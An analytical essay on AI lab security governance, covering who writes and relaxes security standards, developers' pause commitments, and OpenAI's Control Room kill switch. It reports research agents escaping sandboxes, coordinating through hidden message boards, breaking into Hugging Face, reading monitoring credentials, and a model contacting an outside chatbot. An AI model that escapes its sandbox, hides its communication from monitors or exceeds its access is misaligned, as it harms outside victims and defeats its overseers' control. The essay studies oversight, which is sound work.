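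OpenAI also uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, and to handle almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). People remain responsible for high-impact decisions. Using AI is probably the only practical way to review permissions at such a scale, but if two human approvers both rely on the same model's summary of a request, they are much less independent than they appear. A model that searches the whole company for weak points also needs broad read access, so its own permissions are among the most sensitive OpenAI grants. OpenAI has not said who approves them.

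## Who sets the security standard, and who may relax it

Permission to use a cluster tells a researcher nothing about how secure the cluster has to be. That depends on the company's security standard, and on who holds four powers over it:

- **Writing the standard:** deciding what every system must have, such as a sandbox with no route to the internet.
- **Certifying:** inspecting a system and declaring whether it meets the standard.
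- **Granting exceptions:** letting a team work below the standard.
- **Refusing:** preventing work from starting or continuing on a system that falls short.

A security team that can only write the standard and certify systems is an adviser. Suppose it correctly fails a sandbox because a model could escape through an open internet connection. The head of research can still test a model there, with the connection open, if he can grant his own exceptions or if the scheduler accepts jobs for uncertified machines.

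A security inspection would stop tests on uncertified machines if the scheduler rejected jobs for those machines and only someone outside the project could grant an exception. That person need not work in security. Security staff are blamed for break-ins but seldom for delays, so they have a reason to refuse too often. An executive above both the project and the security team may judge better, provided that exceptions expire and someone tracks their combined risk. Exceptions that look harmless individually can add up. If ten of them each gave attackers a hypothetical, independent 2% chance of breaking in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 18%.

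Certificates also go out of date. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites three people who said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed internal tools such as the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems. A researcher could therefore lower the standard by accident, without asking for an exception. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and that its automated system, the Defense Factory, retests repairs after engineers deploy them.

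### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, defined the five security levels against which standards are usually judged. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system can probably keep from stealing the weights.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
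| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The best of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the model, and a developer may be in a poor position to judge that. Experts whom RAND surveyed disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation that had top priority.

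One common measure limits how fast data can leave the cluster. With invented figures, copying two terabytes of model weights at a limit of one megabyte a second would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that Anthropic has such limits but enforces them in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The limit does not protect research secrets, which can be a few lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security*.

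Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by about 2028. In May 2025 she estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4 and others well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 a year later. Both estimates are informal, and recent lapses give some reason to doubt the later one. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They used the model without taking its weights, so this did not directly test SL3, but a company at that level should be able to withstand much more determined insiders.

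RAND designed its security levels to prevent theft. The Hugging Face break-in was a different problem because the attacker was the developer's own model. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their models as a new type of insider. Some measures, such as cutting off outgoing connections, help against both dangers. But a company could guard its weights very well and still give a model under test too much access to other people's systems.

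### RAND's later report

RAND later studied how to get companies to adopt a security standard. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a regime needs a capable body to run it, security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When any of these four was weak, companies complied less and had more frequent security gaps.

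Three of the four correspond to powers inside a company. Requirements correspond to the power to write the standard, verification to the power to certify, and enforcement to the power to refuse. The evidence concerns whole industries, but it is reasonable to expect a security team without enforcement power to have the same trouble as a regulator without it.

Mitch and colleagues then set out four options for the United States.

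| Option | Who would set the requirements | What a developer that fails would face | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Penalties, suspended operations, public disclosure | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Federal procurement authorities | Loss of authorisation to serve the government | Medium | Medium |
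| Industry certification | A consortium of companies and other parties | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Market pressure | Low | Low |

They do not recommend one option for every case. They write that someone who thinks frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm has reason to prefer government enforcement and strict standards, while a more measured view of the risk may justify a lighter regime. In their table, only the government-enforced regime can suspend a developer's operations. A consortium can revoke a developer's certificate, but the developer can keep training without it.

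### What developers commit to

Developers currently work under something close to the fourth option, so each largely chooses its own level. OpenAI names no RAND level in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says its security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Outsiders therefore do part of the certifying, but they check whether a company runs its security properly, and a company can pass without being able to resist a foreign intelligence agency.

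OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to a standard that gets stricter as models become more dangerous. It requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches "Critical" capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, even if the company never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls this an exception among developers' policies, but notes that OpenAI leaves the measures vague and that some internal models might never undergo the tests that would show they are Critical. OpenAI's leadership makes the final judgement, as it does for other safeguards.

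Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels, recommending higher ones as models cross its capability thresholds. Outsiders usually can't tell which attackers the other developers mean to withstand. Most developers promise to secure their weights, but that can mean anything from SL1 to SL5.

Anthropic's commitments changed most in 2026. Under its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, released in February, separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and put SL4 in the second group. The July version keeps this division.

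| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
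| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious research projects on security; central logs of all critical development work, searched by AI | Security roughly at SL4, with limits on insiders up to the chief executive |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's label for a package of protections against misuse and theft. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection in February, and that it promised to match a competitor's measures if they work better and cost about the same. So the company's systems may have been just as secure the day after the change. But Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise about the next level, along with its commitment to pause.

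Anthropic sets such goals in a separate document, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". The roadmap says the company will try not to make a goal easier simply because it cannot meet it. In April Anthropic reported that it had launched the planned research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work in progress.

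Anthropic also grades its own progress. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides what counts as a good argument. The outside reviews that Anthropic added to its Risk Reports partly address this objection. Every full-time employee can also read the unredacted roadmap, which provides an internal check because the engineers working on a security goal would see if an executive dropped it.

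In its table, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, no insider, including the CEO and the most privileged engineers, should be able to get round the rules on using models internally. The CEO could not relax such a standard alone. The recommendation is for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to adopt it unilaterally.

### OpenAI's rules of August 2026

OpenAI used the power to refuse on a large scale in August 2026. On 6 August, it concluded from its evaluations of Astra that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model has Critical capability if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal.

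The next day OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and a pause in internal Astra work that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the *Preparedness Framework* required the slowdown. By 18 August the strictest security level applied to all Astra work, OpenAI's cyber models and all other cyber-related jobs. Some Astra training and tests already complied and continued, while the rest had to wait until engineers moved them to compliant environments.

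OpenAI does not name who wrote these rules or who decides whether an environment complies. Stuckey's team may have drafted the standard for executives to approve. OpenAI clearly exercised the powers to write, certify and refuse. It is unknown whether its security team could have refused over a research head's objections.

The company has not described any way to get an exception, but the rules had limits that left some work outside them:

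- Jobs involving neither Astra nor cybersecurity did not need the strictest level, though any job running code that a model had written still needed stronger isolation than before.
- The two-week training pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy.
- While the largest planned run was on hold, smaller training runs and tests went ahead.

Safety and alignment jobs, though first in the queue, had to meet the same standard as everyone else's.

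These limits give some power to whoever classifies the work. A team training a model to find software bugs could call the job ordinary programming or cybersecurity, and for a model other than Astra, the label could determine whether the job has to wait. OpenAI does not say who settles such cases. A developer can address this by having its security team assign the label, or by applying the strict standard to any job whose label is in doubt.

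OpenAI's standard had been looser for research than for customers in at least one respect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on the company's public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Researchers sometimes have good reason to switch such safeguards off, since they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses every hacking task. But the sandbox then has to make up for the missing safeguards, and OpenAI's sandbox failed to do so in July.

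The August rules depended on what Astra could do, even though OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A company in a hurry could have used that result to justify relaxing the standard. Keeping it was safer, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave worse in situations its developers did not think to simulate.

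### Whether competition makes strong security unaffordable

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", as quoted by NDTV. The argument behind this view is that strong security slows research and a company that falls behind its rivals loses, so its leaders will choose speed whatever they think of the risk.

There is good evidence that security slows research. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Astra's release slipped by some weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026). The company also confirmed moving a quarter of its product engineers off product work and onto security, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من الوصول إلى معلومات حساسة داخل "أوبن إيه آي* (2026).

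Much of this probably came from moving existing work to new environments in a hurry. A company that built its clusters to a high standard from the start would avoid some of it. Other burdens would recur every year. Researchers under strict security wait for approval before running experiments or using new tools, and can discuss their results with fewer colleagues. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as the US government does in its secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Safety researchers would be slowed too, perhaps more than others, because many of their experiments need broad access to the newest model.

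It is less clear that a slower company loses, because this depends on its lead and on how long the slowdown lasts. In an invented example, a developer is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. A single three-week pause leaves it nine weeks ahead. A standard that slows all its research by 10% sets it back 5.2 weeks a year, so a rival without that standard catches up in a little over two years. The argument is therefore weak against a pause like OpenAI's and much stronger against the permanent restrictions of SL4 or SL5.

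A developer can also lose the race through poor security. If thieves take the weights and pass them to the rival, the 12-week lead disappears at once. Suppose the stricter standard lowers the yearly chance of this by 20 percentage points. That saves an average of 2.4 weeks a year, slightly less than half the time lost to the standard. Thiergart worries more about sabotage. Once AI systems do most AI research, a developer might never catch up after a rival disrupts its training, though she admits that nobody knows how long recovery would take. If she is right, even a leader who cared only about winning would accept a lot of delay for better security.

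Based on the theft figures alone, that leader would still choose the weaker standard. The calculation leaves out the harm that stolen weights could do to everyone else, which the company would not have to pay for. Mitch and colleagues found that the founders of the regimes they studied reasoned the same way, believing that market forces would not produce enough security.

Anthropic makes a related argument based on safety rather than profit. If one developer pauses to add protections and the others continue, Anthropic writes, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. The argument is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic, since it can justify postponing almost any expensive measure that a rival has not adopted.

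The conduct of OpenAI's leaders before July 2026 fits DePue's view. Around 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messages. Staff who took security worries to top executives and the board in those years sometimes concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. The executives who received the two warnings that Frenkel and colleagues describe also put the release schedule first.

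In August, OpenAI chose to delay its Astra model, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Leaders therefore don't always choose speed, but the conditions were unusual. OpenAI's models had already hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and officials were asking questions. Carrying on as before might have harmed the company more than a delay.

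The pause on Astra is somewhat better evidence than the wider training pause, because Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had written the rule before the model existed, and it stopped work when the evaluations met the rule's condition. The recent Hugging Face affair probably also made executives readier to say that they could not rule out Critical capability. But when a rule has been published in advance, the people who want to continue have to justify breaking it, and nobody has to make the case for a delay from scratch.

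That protection lasts only as long as the rule does, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI says the new version will build on the current one and go beyond it, which would make the standard stricter. But later leaders could also rewrite the framework to loosen the standard for every model at once, without granting any exceptions.

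Thiergart instead suggests that governments offset the burden of security by giving developers cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, once they reach a given security level. In the invented example, a developer that gained three weeks a year from faster construction would recover more than half of the time it lost to the strict standard.

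## Who can stop a training run

A job that meets the security standard may still go wrong once it is running. Someone must then halt it, and "stopping" can mean any of three decisions:

- **Stopping a job:** ending or suspending one training run or test. This takes a credential and a few minutes.
- **Pausing a programme:** halting a whole class of work, such as all RL on the newest models, for days or weeks. This takes authority over several teams.
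- **Blocking a release:** keeping a finished model from customers. The developer can go on using the model itself and training its successor.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a job | Researchers and automated monitors; the safety, security and research teams after a serious alert | No post named |
| Pausing a programme | Presumably the chief executive or a designee; nobody named for the pauses of 2026 | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer, who approve development plans |
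| Blocking a release | The chief executive or a designee; the board and its Safety and Security Committee | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer; for some Risk Reports, also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

An engineer can stop a run at night, but the team can restart it in the morning. A director's decision to block a release does not stop the company from using the model internally.

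### The Hugging Face incident as a chain of decisions

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the break-in lists the decisions by date and team, without naming individuals. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
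|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No action reported |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | A shared service had crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of a serious compromise | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
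| 7 July | Some repairs were in place | Cyber tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, 55 days after its staff first saw the unusual activity, OpenAI understood what had happened.

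A test of hacking skill is supposed to produce traffic that looks like an attack, so an alert traced to ExploitGym could easily be mistaken for the test working as planned, which makes the advice of 27 June easier to understand. OpenAI does not say who received the advice or whether that person could have overruled it.

While OpenAI was repairing the crashed service in early July, the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response, although responders had noticed the board a week earlier.

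Stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were running in tests after the 7 July restart. Keeping all cyber tests paused until someone had explained the messages might well have prevented it. That arguably makes the restart the most damaging decision in the chain, and OpenAI has not disclosed who made it. Acting in May might also have helped, because the agents that built a new message board in July ran on a model trained while the earlier board was in use, and they may have picked up the habit there.

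After 20 July, OpenAI still needed several days to stop the model everywhere. It reported that it had shut down all jobs using that family of models by 23 July, and it ended training and inference for the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the family. The company apparently had no complete list of where these models were running.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. A stop mechanism therefore has to work even if the agents have taken over the systems around them.

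OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It says it is centralising how it handles incidents and separately reviewing how it responds when a model misbehaves during training or tests.

### How Control Room works

In September an automatic stop failed at OpenAI. A research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff who expect an automatic system to stop dangerous runs may assume that a run it hasn't stopped is safe.

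On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that decides whether each research job may keep using a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.
2. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised.
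4. To stop the job, a monitor sends Control Room a termination request with that identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its further requests.
5. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it works again.

OpenAI put the stop function in the inference engine because research code is spread across many teams and changes constantly. If each program had its own stop function, every team would have to maintain it. There are far fewer inference engines, and they work in much the same way.

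Either a researcher or a monitor can give the order to cut off a job's access to the model through Control Room, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The job's own program may keep running, but it can get no more output from the model through this system. In practice, that ends a reinforcement learning (RL) run, since the model learns from its own attempts. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, doesn't need the model's output, so Control Room probably can't stop it.

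Control Room partly fills the gap in public documents about who may pause a model in internal use. OpenAI has not said whether a researcher can stop another team's job, or who can authorise a stopped job to start again. It also has not published how often staff or monitors have used the system, or how many of the resulting stops were false alarms.

Requiring safety cases gives power to the people who approve them. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, these are senior reviewers who each have a veto, so a refusal by any of them should now keep a job from starting. It is less clear what happens if a reviewer withdraws approval during a run. Approval matters most if withdrawing it also cancels the job's authorisation, but the published descriptions don't mention this.

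Refusing every request when Control Room fails is the safer choice, because an attacker gains nothing by disabling it. But an ordinary software fault could then halt much of OpenAI's research. If that happens often, research leaders will want a way around the refusals, and the power to grant one will be as important as the power to stop a run. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, reported that the refusal covered only frontier research at launch, with the rest to follow within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

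### An hour with human judgement, 35 seconds without

OpenAI's published targets allow a rough estimate of how long a dangerous job could continue. The two longer targets come from its August post about its new monitoring.

| Stage | When the clock starts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an alert | When the monitoring system surfaces the activity | 30 minutes |
| Rule out a false alarm, or pause the activity | Not stated, presumably when the system pages staff | 30 minutes |
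| Cut the job off from the model | When Control Room receives the instruction | 35 seconds |

Together these come to 60 minutes and 35 seconds, if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. The real delay could be longer. The first clock does not cover the time before the monitors detect anything, which was weeks in the Hugging Face case. If the second clock starts only when someone answers the page, any delay in answering adds to the total. Control Room's 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to send the instruction after deciding to stop.

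OpenAI set the two half-hour targets almost three months before it announced Control Room, and it may have shortened them since. It says only that it "aims" to meet the first. The total is therefore OpenAI's stated goal, and the shutdown in September took about two and a half times as long.

If a monitor sends the stop order itself, staff don't have to be alerted first or spend half an hour deciding. The job then ends at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order, about a hundredth of the delay when staff decide. At a hypothetical rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent could take about 360 further actions under the staff procedure, but only three or four after an automatic order.

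The drawback of automatic stops is false alarms. In another invented example, monitors raise 50 serious alerts a week, 48 of them false, and each stopped job loses two hours to the restart. False alarms would then waste 96 hours of job time a week. Research leaders would soon ask the safety team to make the monitors less sensitive, so they would miss more real cases.

A developer can avoid much of this by suspending the job first and judging it afterwards. OpenAI did this on a small scale with the long-running model whose access it restored in July. The same approach would suit a large run, as long as someone outside the team makes the judgement. A false alarm would then delay the run by at most half an hour, plus the time to resume. However, published accounts of Control Room describe terminating jobs but do not mention suspending them.

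### Who decided OpenAI's pauses

Control Room deals with single jobs, while the pauses of August and September covered a large part of OpenAI's research. The August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune. OpenAI's announcement attributes the decision only to "we". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters beforehand, which suggests that he supported the pause and perhaps helped decide it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, Altman or someone he had designated would have made the formal decision on safeguards.

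OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The framework's rule for Critical models gave OpenAI a separate reason to halt work on Astra, but it did not require the two-week pause on other models, so somebody chose to impose that pause.

The September pause followed the run that contacted the chatbot. It stopped RL training and internal inference for OpenAI's frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That implies a start date of about 20 September. Again, OpenAI did not say who made the decision. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", quoted in Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

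That condition left the restart to OpenAI's own judgement. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By then, outsiders had missed the chance to comment on whether training should resume. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness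 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A stricter arrangement would name the person who can restart training and require someone else to confirm that the repairs work. Restarting is harder to get right than stopping, because by the time of a restart people are less alarmed and every team with jobs waiting wants training to resume.

### The Safety and Security Committee

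On 28 September, during the same pause, OpenAI said it would hold back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was less likely than its predecessors to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between such persistence and staying within limits.

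Neither CBS News nor Beaumont mentions any role for the board's Safety and Security Committee, the body outside management with the clearest power over releases. Management may have consulted the committee privately, or it may have acted before it had to.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety committee has four members and can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. The legal basis for its role is a set of agreements OpenAI made in October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI needed their consent to reorganise as a company that could raise capital more easily, and oversight by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was a central condition. OpenAI also promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. These agreements give the committee firmer standing than the Safety Advisory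 Group, which exists under a policy that management can rewrite.

Kolter sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but not on the board of the business. He can attend the business board's meetings and see the AI safety information it receives. Altman left the committee in 2024, a change widely seen as making it more independent. The committee's other three members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US military's Cyber Command, also sat on OpenAI's board in November 2025.

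Kolter described the committee's power more modestly than O'Brien did, saying it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order if management is allowed to refuse it. The difference matters less if management expects the full board to back the committee, because the board can overrule executives.

In 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified that it had used its influence and made two formal requests for delay. It is not publicly known to have blocked a release against management's wishes.

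The power to halt releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. The committee was involved afterwards, when OpenAI reviewed the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", as Fortune (2026) reported. The *Preparedness Framework* also gives the committee oversight of safeguards during development, but O'Brien mentions only a power to halt releases. To stop a dangerous run, the committee would also need to hear about it while it was still under way, and in June and July even the leaders in charge of incident response lacked the crucial facts.

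### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training if a new model needed stronger safeguards than it had, until those safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and moved the judgement into the Risk Reports, so a missing safeguard no longer automatically leads to a pause.

Anthropic's main reason was that, in its view, a developer that pauses alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. The old promise was also about to become harder to keep. The next level of safeguards might have required something like SL4 security, which leading developers had probably not reached. Applied strictly, the rule could have halted training for a year or more, and Anthropic could not know how long its rivals would have carried on.

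But a commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company and rivals continue. If the company drops the commitment as that situation approaches, the commitment never gave outsiders much assurance.

Critics had made a similar complaint about an earlier change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully meeting that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. It also pointed out that it had defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level, and a marked-up copy of the policy on its website discussed the change. Obsolete questioned the value of a commitment that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny.

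The 2026 change was much more open than that, since Anthropic published its reasons. The remaining objection is Mowshowitz's, that the company now judges its own argument for safety. The newsletter Tech Trenches made a related point in June about Anthropic's separate pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. It said Anthropic would never have to keep this promise, because at least one rival would refuse.

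### Anthropic's pauses in practice

Anthropic has halted work several times since dropping the rule. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. As with OpenAI, the reports attribute the decision to the company and name no individual. Anthropic's policy suggests that the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer made the decision, but a research or security executive might equally have ordered a pause in response to an incident.

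On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company wanted more time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from research teams to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.

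Reassigning those people makes the delay more credible, since a company that only wanted good publicity would have less reason to take senior staff off its main work. Postponing a run is also much easier than stopping one under way, because no team loses work in progress, although a long delay can leave processors idle if there are no other jobs to run. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

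Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders could not verify the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. It also found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay a month earlier, in a filing to sell shares dated 26 October, which listed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors. The filing gives Anthropic's account some support. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, so the newsletter accepts that the company did postpone something.

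Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Much of what makes a model safer to run for long periods also makes it more useful, so how much work the rule stops will depend on how projects are classified. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic classifies the projects itself. Amodei has called for regulators with the power to block training, but until a government creates such a regulator, Anthropic's executives can shorten the 14 days or start the January run early without asking anyone outside the company.

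## When those responsible lack the power to decide

Limited authority means being responsible for an outcome without the power to secure it. A chief information security officer, for example, may have to answer for break-ins but be unable to shut down an unsafe cluster, either because she lacks the right to or because the engineers she depends on take orders from someone else. Her employer can correct this by giving her the power or by making whoever has it answer for the break-ins. OpenAI's superalignment team had the same problem when leadership refused its requests for processors.

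Everyone at a large company has limits on what they can decide alone, and some of these limits are deliberate, such as the rule that two people must approve access to model weights. A limit becomes a weakness when the person responsible can't get a decision from anyone, or when the person who decides isn't accountable for the result.

### Signs of limited authority

The weakness leaves traces in records that most companies already keep:

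- **Unanswered warnings:** an employee reports a danger in writing, and nobody who could act on it replies.
- **Reviews that never take place:** policy requires a yearly inspection of a system, but nobody can produce the last one.
- **Exceptions that never expire:** teams keep working below the security standard after their permission should have ended.
- **Fixes that wait for another team:** security staff know how to repair a fault, but the engineers who must do it have other priorities.

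Simple counts can help show when a security team lacks the power to decide. Suppose a company grants 40 security exceptions a year, spread evenly, each for 60 days. If they expire on schedule, about seven should be in force on any given day. An inspector who finds 31 knows that either someone keeps renewing them or nobody is able to end them. For repairs, it helps to know how long each team held the work. If a repair took 45 days and spent 40 of them in another team's queue, the security team could not have finished it much sooner by working harder.

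Each sign can have an innocent explanation. An executive may have listened to the CISO, weighed the delay against the danger and decided against her. She got a fair hearing if the person deciding had the power to grant her request, looked at the evidence, gave a reason that addressed the danger, and took responsibility for the remaining risk.

| Record | After a fair hearing | Where authority is missing |
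|---|---|---|
| Warning | A dated reply from someone able to act, with reasons that address the danger | No reply, or a reply about the schedule only |
| Review | The review took place, and a named executive accepted the faults it found | Nobody could make the team stop work for it |
| Exception | A new decision and a new end date at each renewal | It continues because nobody can end it |
| Repair | A manager over both teams set the date | No date, and no manager over both teams knows of the delay |

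A single lost argument seldom shows whether a CISO has real influence. She does if she sometimes wins when her request means an expensive delay, but she probably has little if she wins only when nobody minds. A CISO who asks for too much will also lose often, so it helps to check how many of the dangers she warned about later occurred.

People with all the authority they need can still fail if they don't understand the danger. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff apparently misjudged a suspicious test when they advised that it could continue. The leaders handling the repairs in July did not know that the agents' messages mattered.

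### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

The emails that Frenkel and colleagues viewed are the best documented possible example of limited authority at OpenAI. "Ignored", the word in their article's headline, is slightly too strong, because executives did reply to the two employees. But the reported reply was about the release date rather than the danger, which suggests that the employees' concerns didn't get a fair hearing.

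The article does not say what jobs the two employees held. If they ran the monitoring, they were responsible for something they could not get done. If they were researchers who had noticed a gap in someone else's work, the question is whether the person responsible for that work could have closed it.

Two employees also said that colleagues had for months raised concerns about testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. Slow action is a different failure from dismissal, since somebody must have accepted the request, and a shortage of engineers may have caused the delay.

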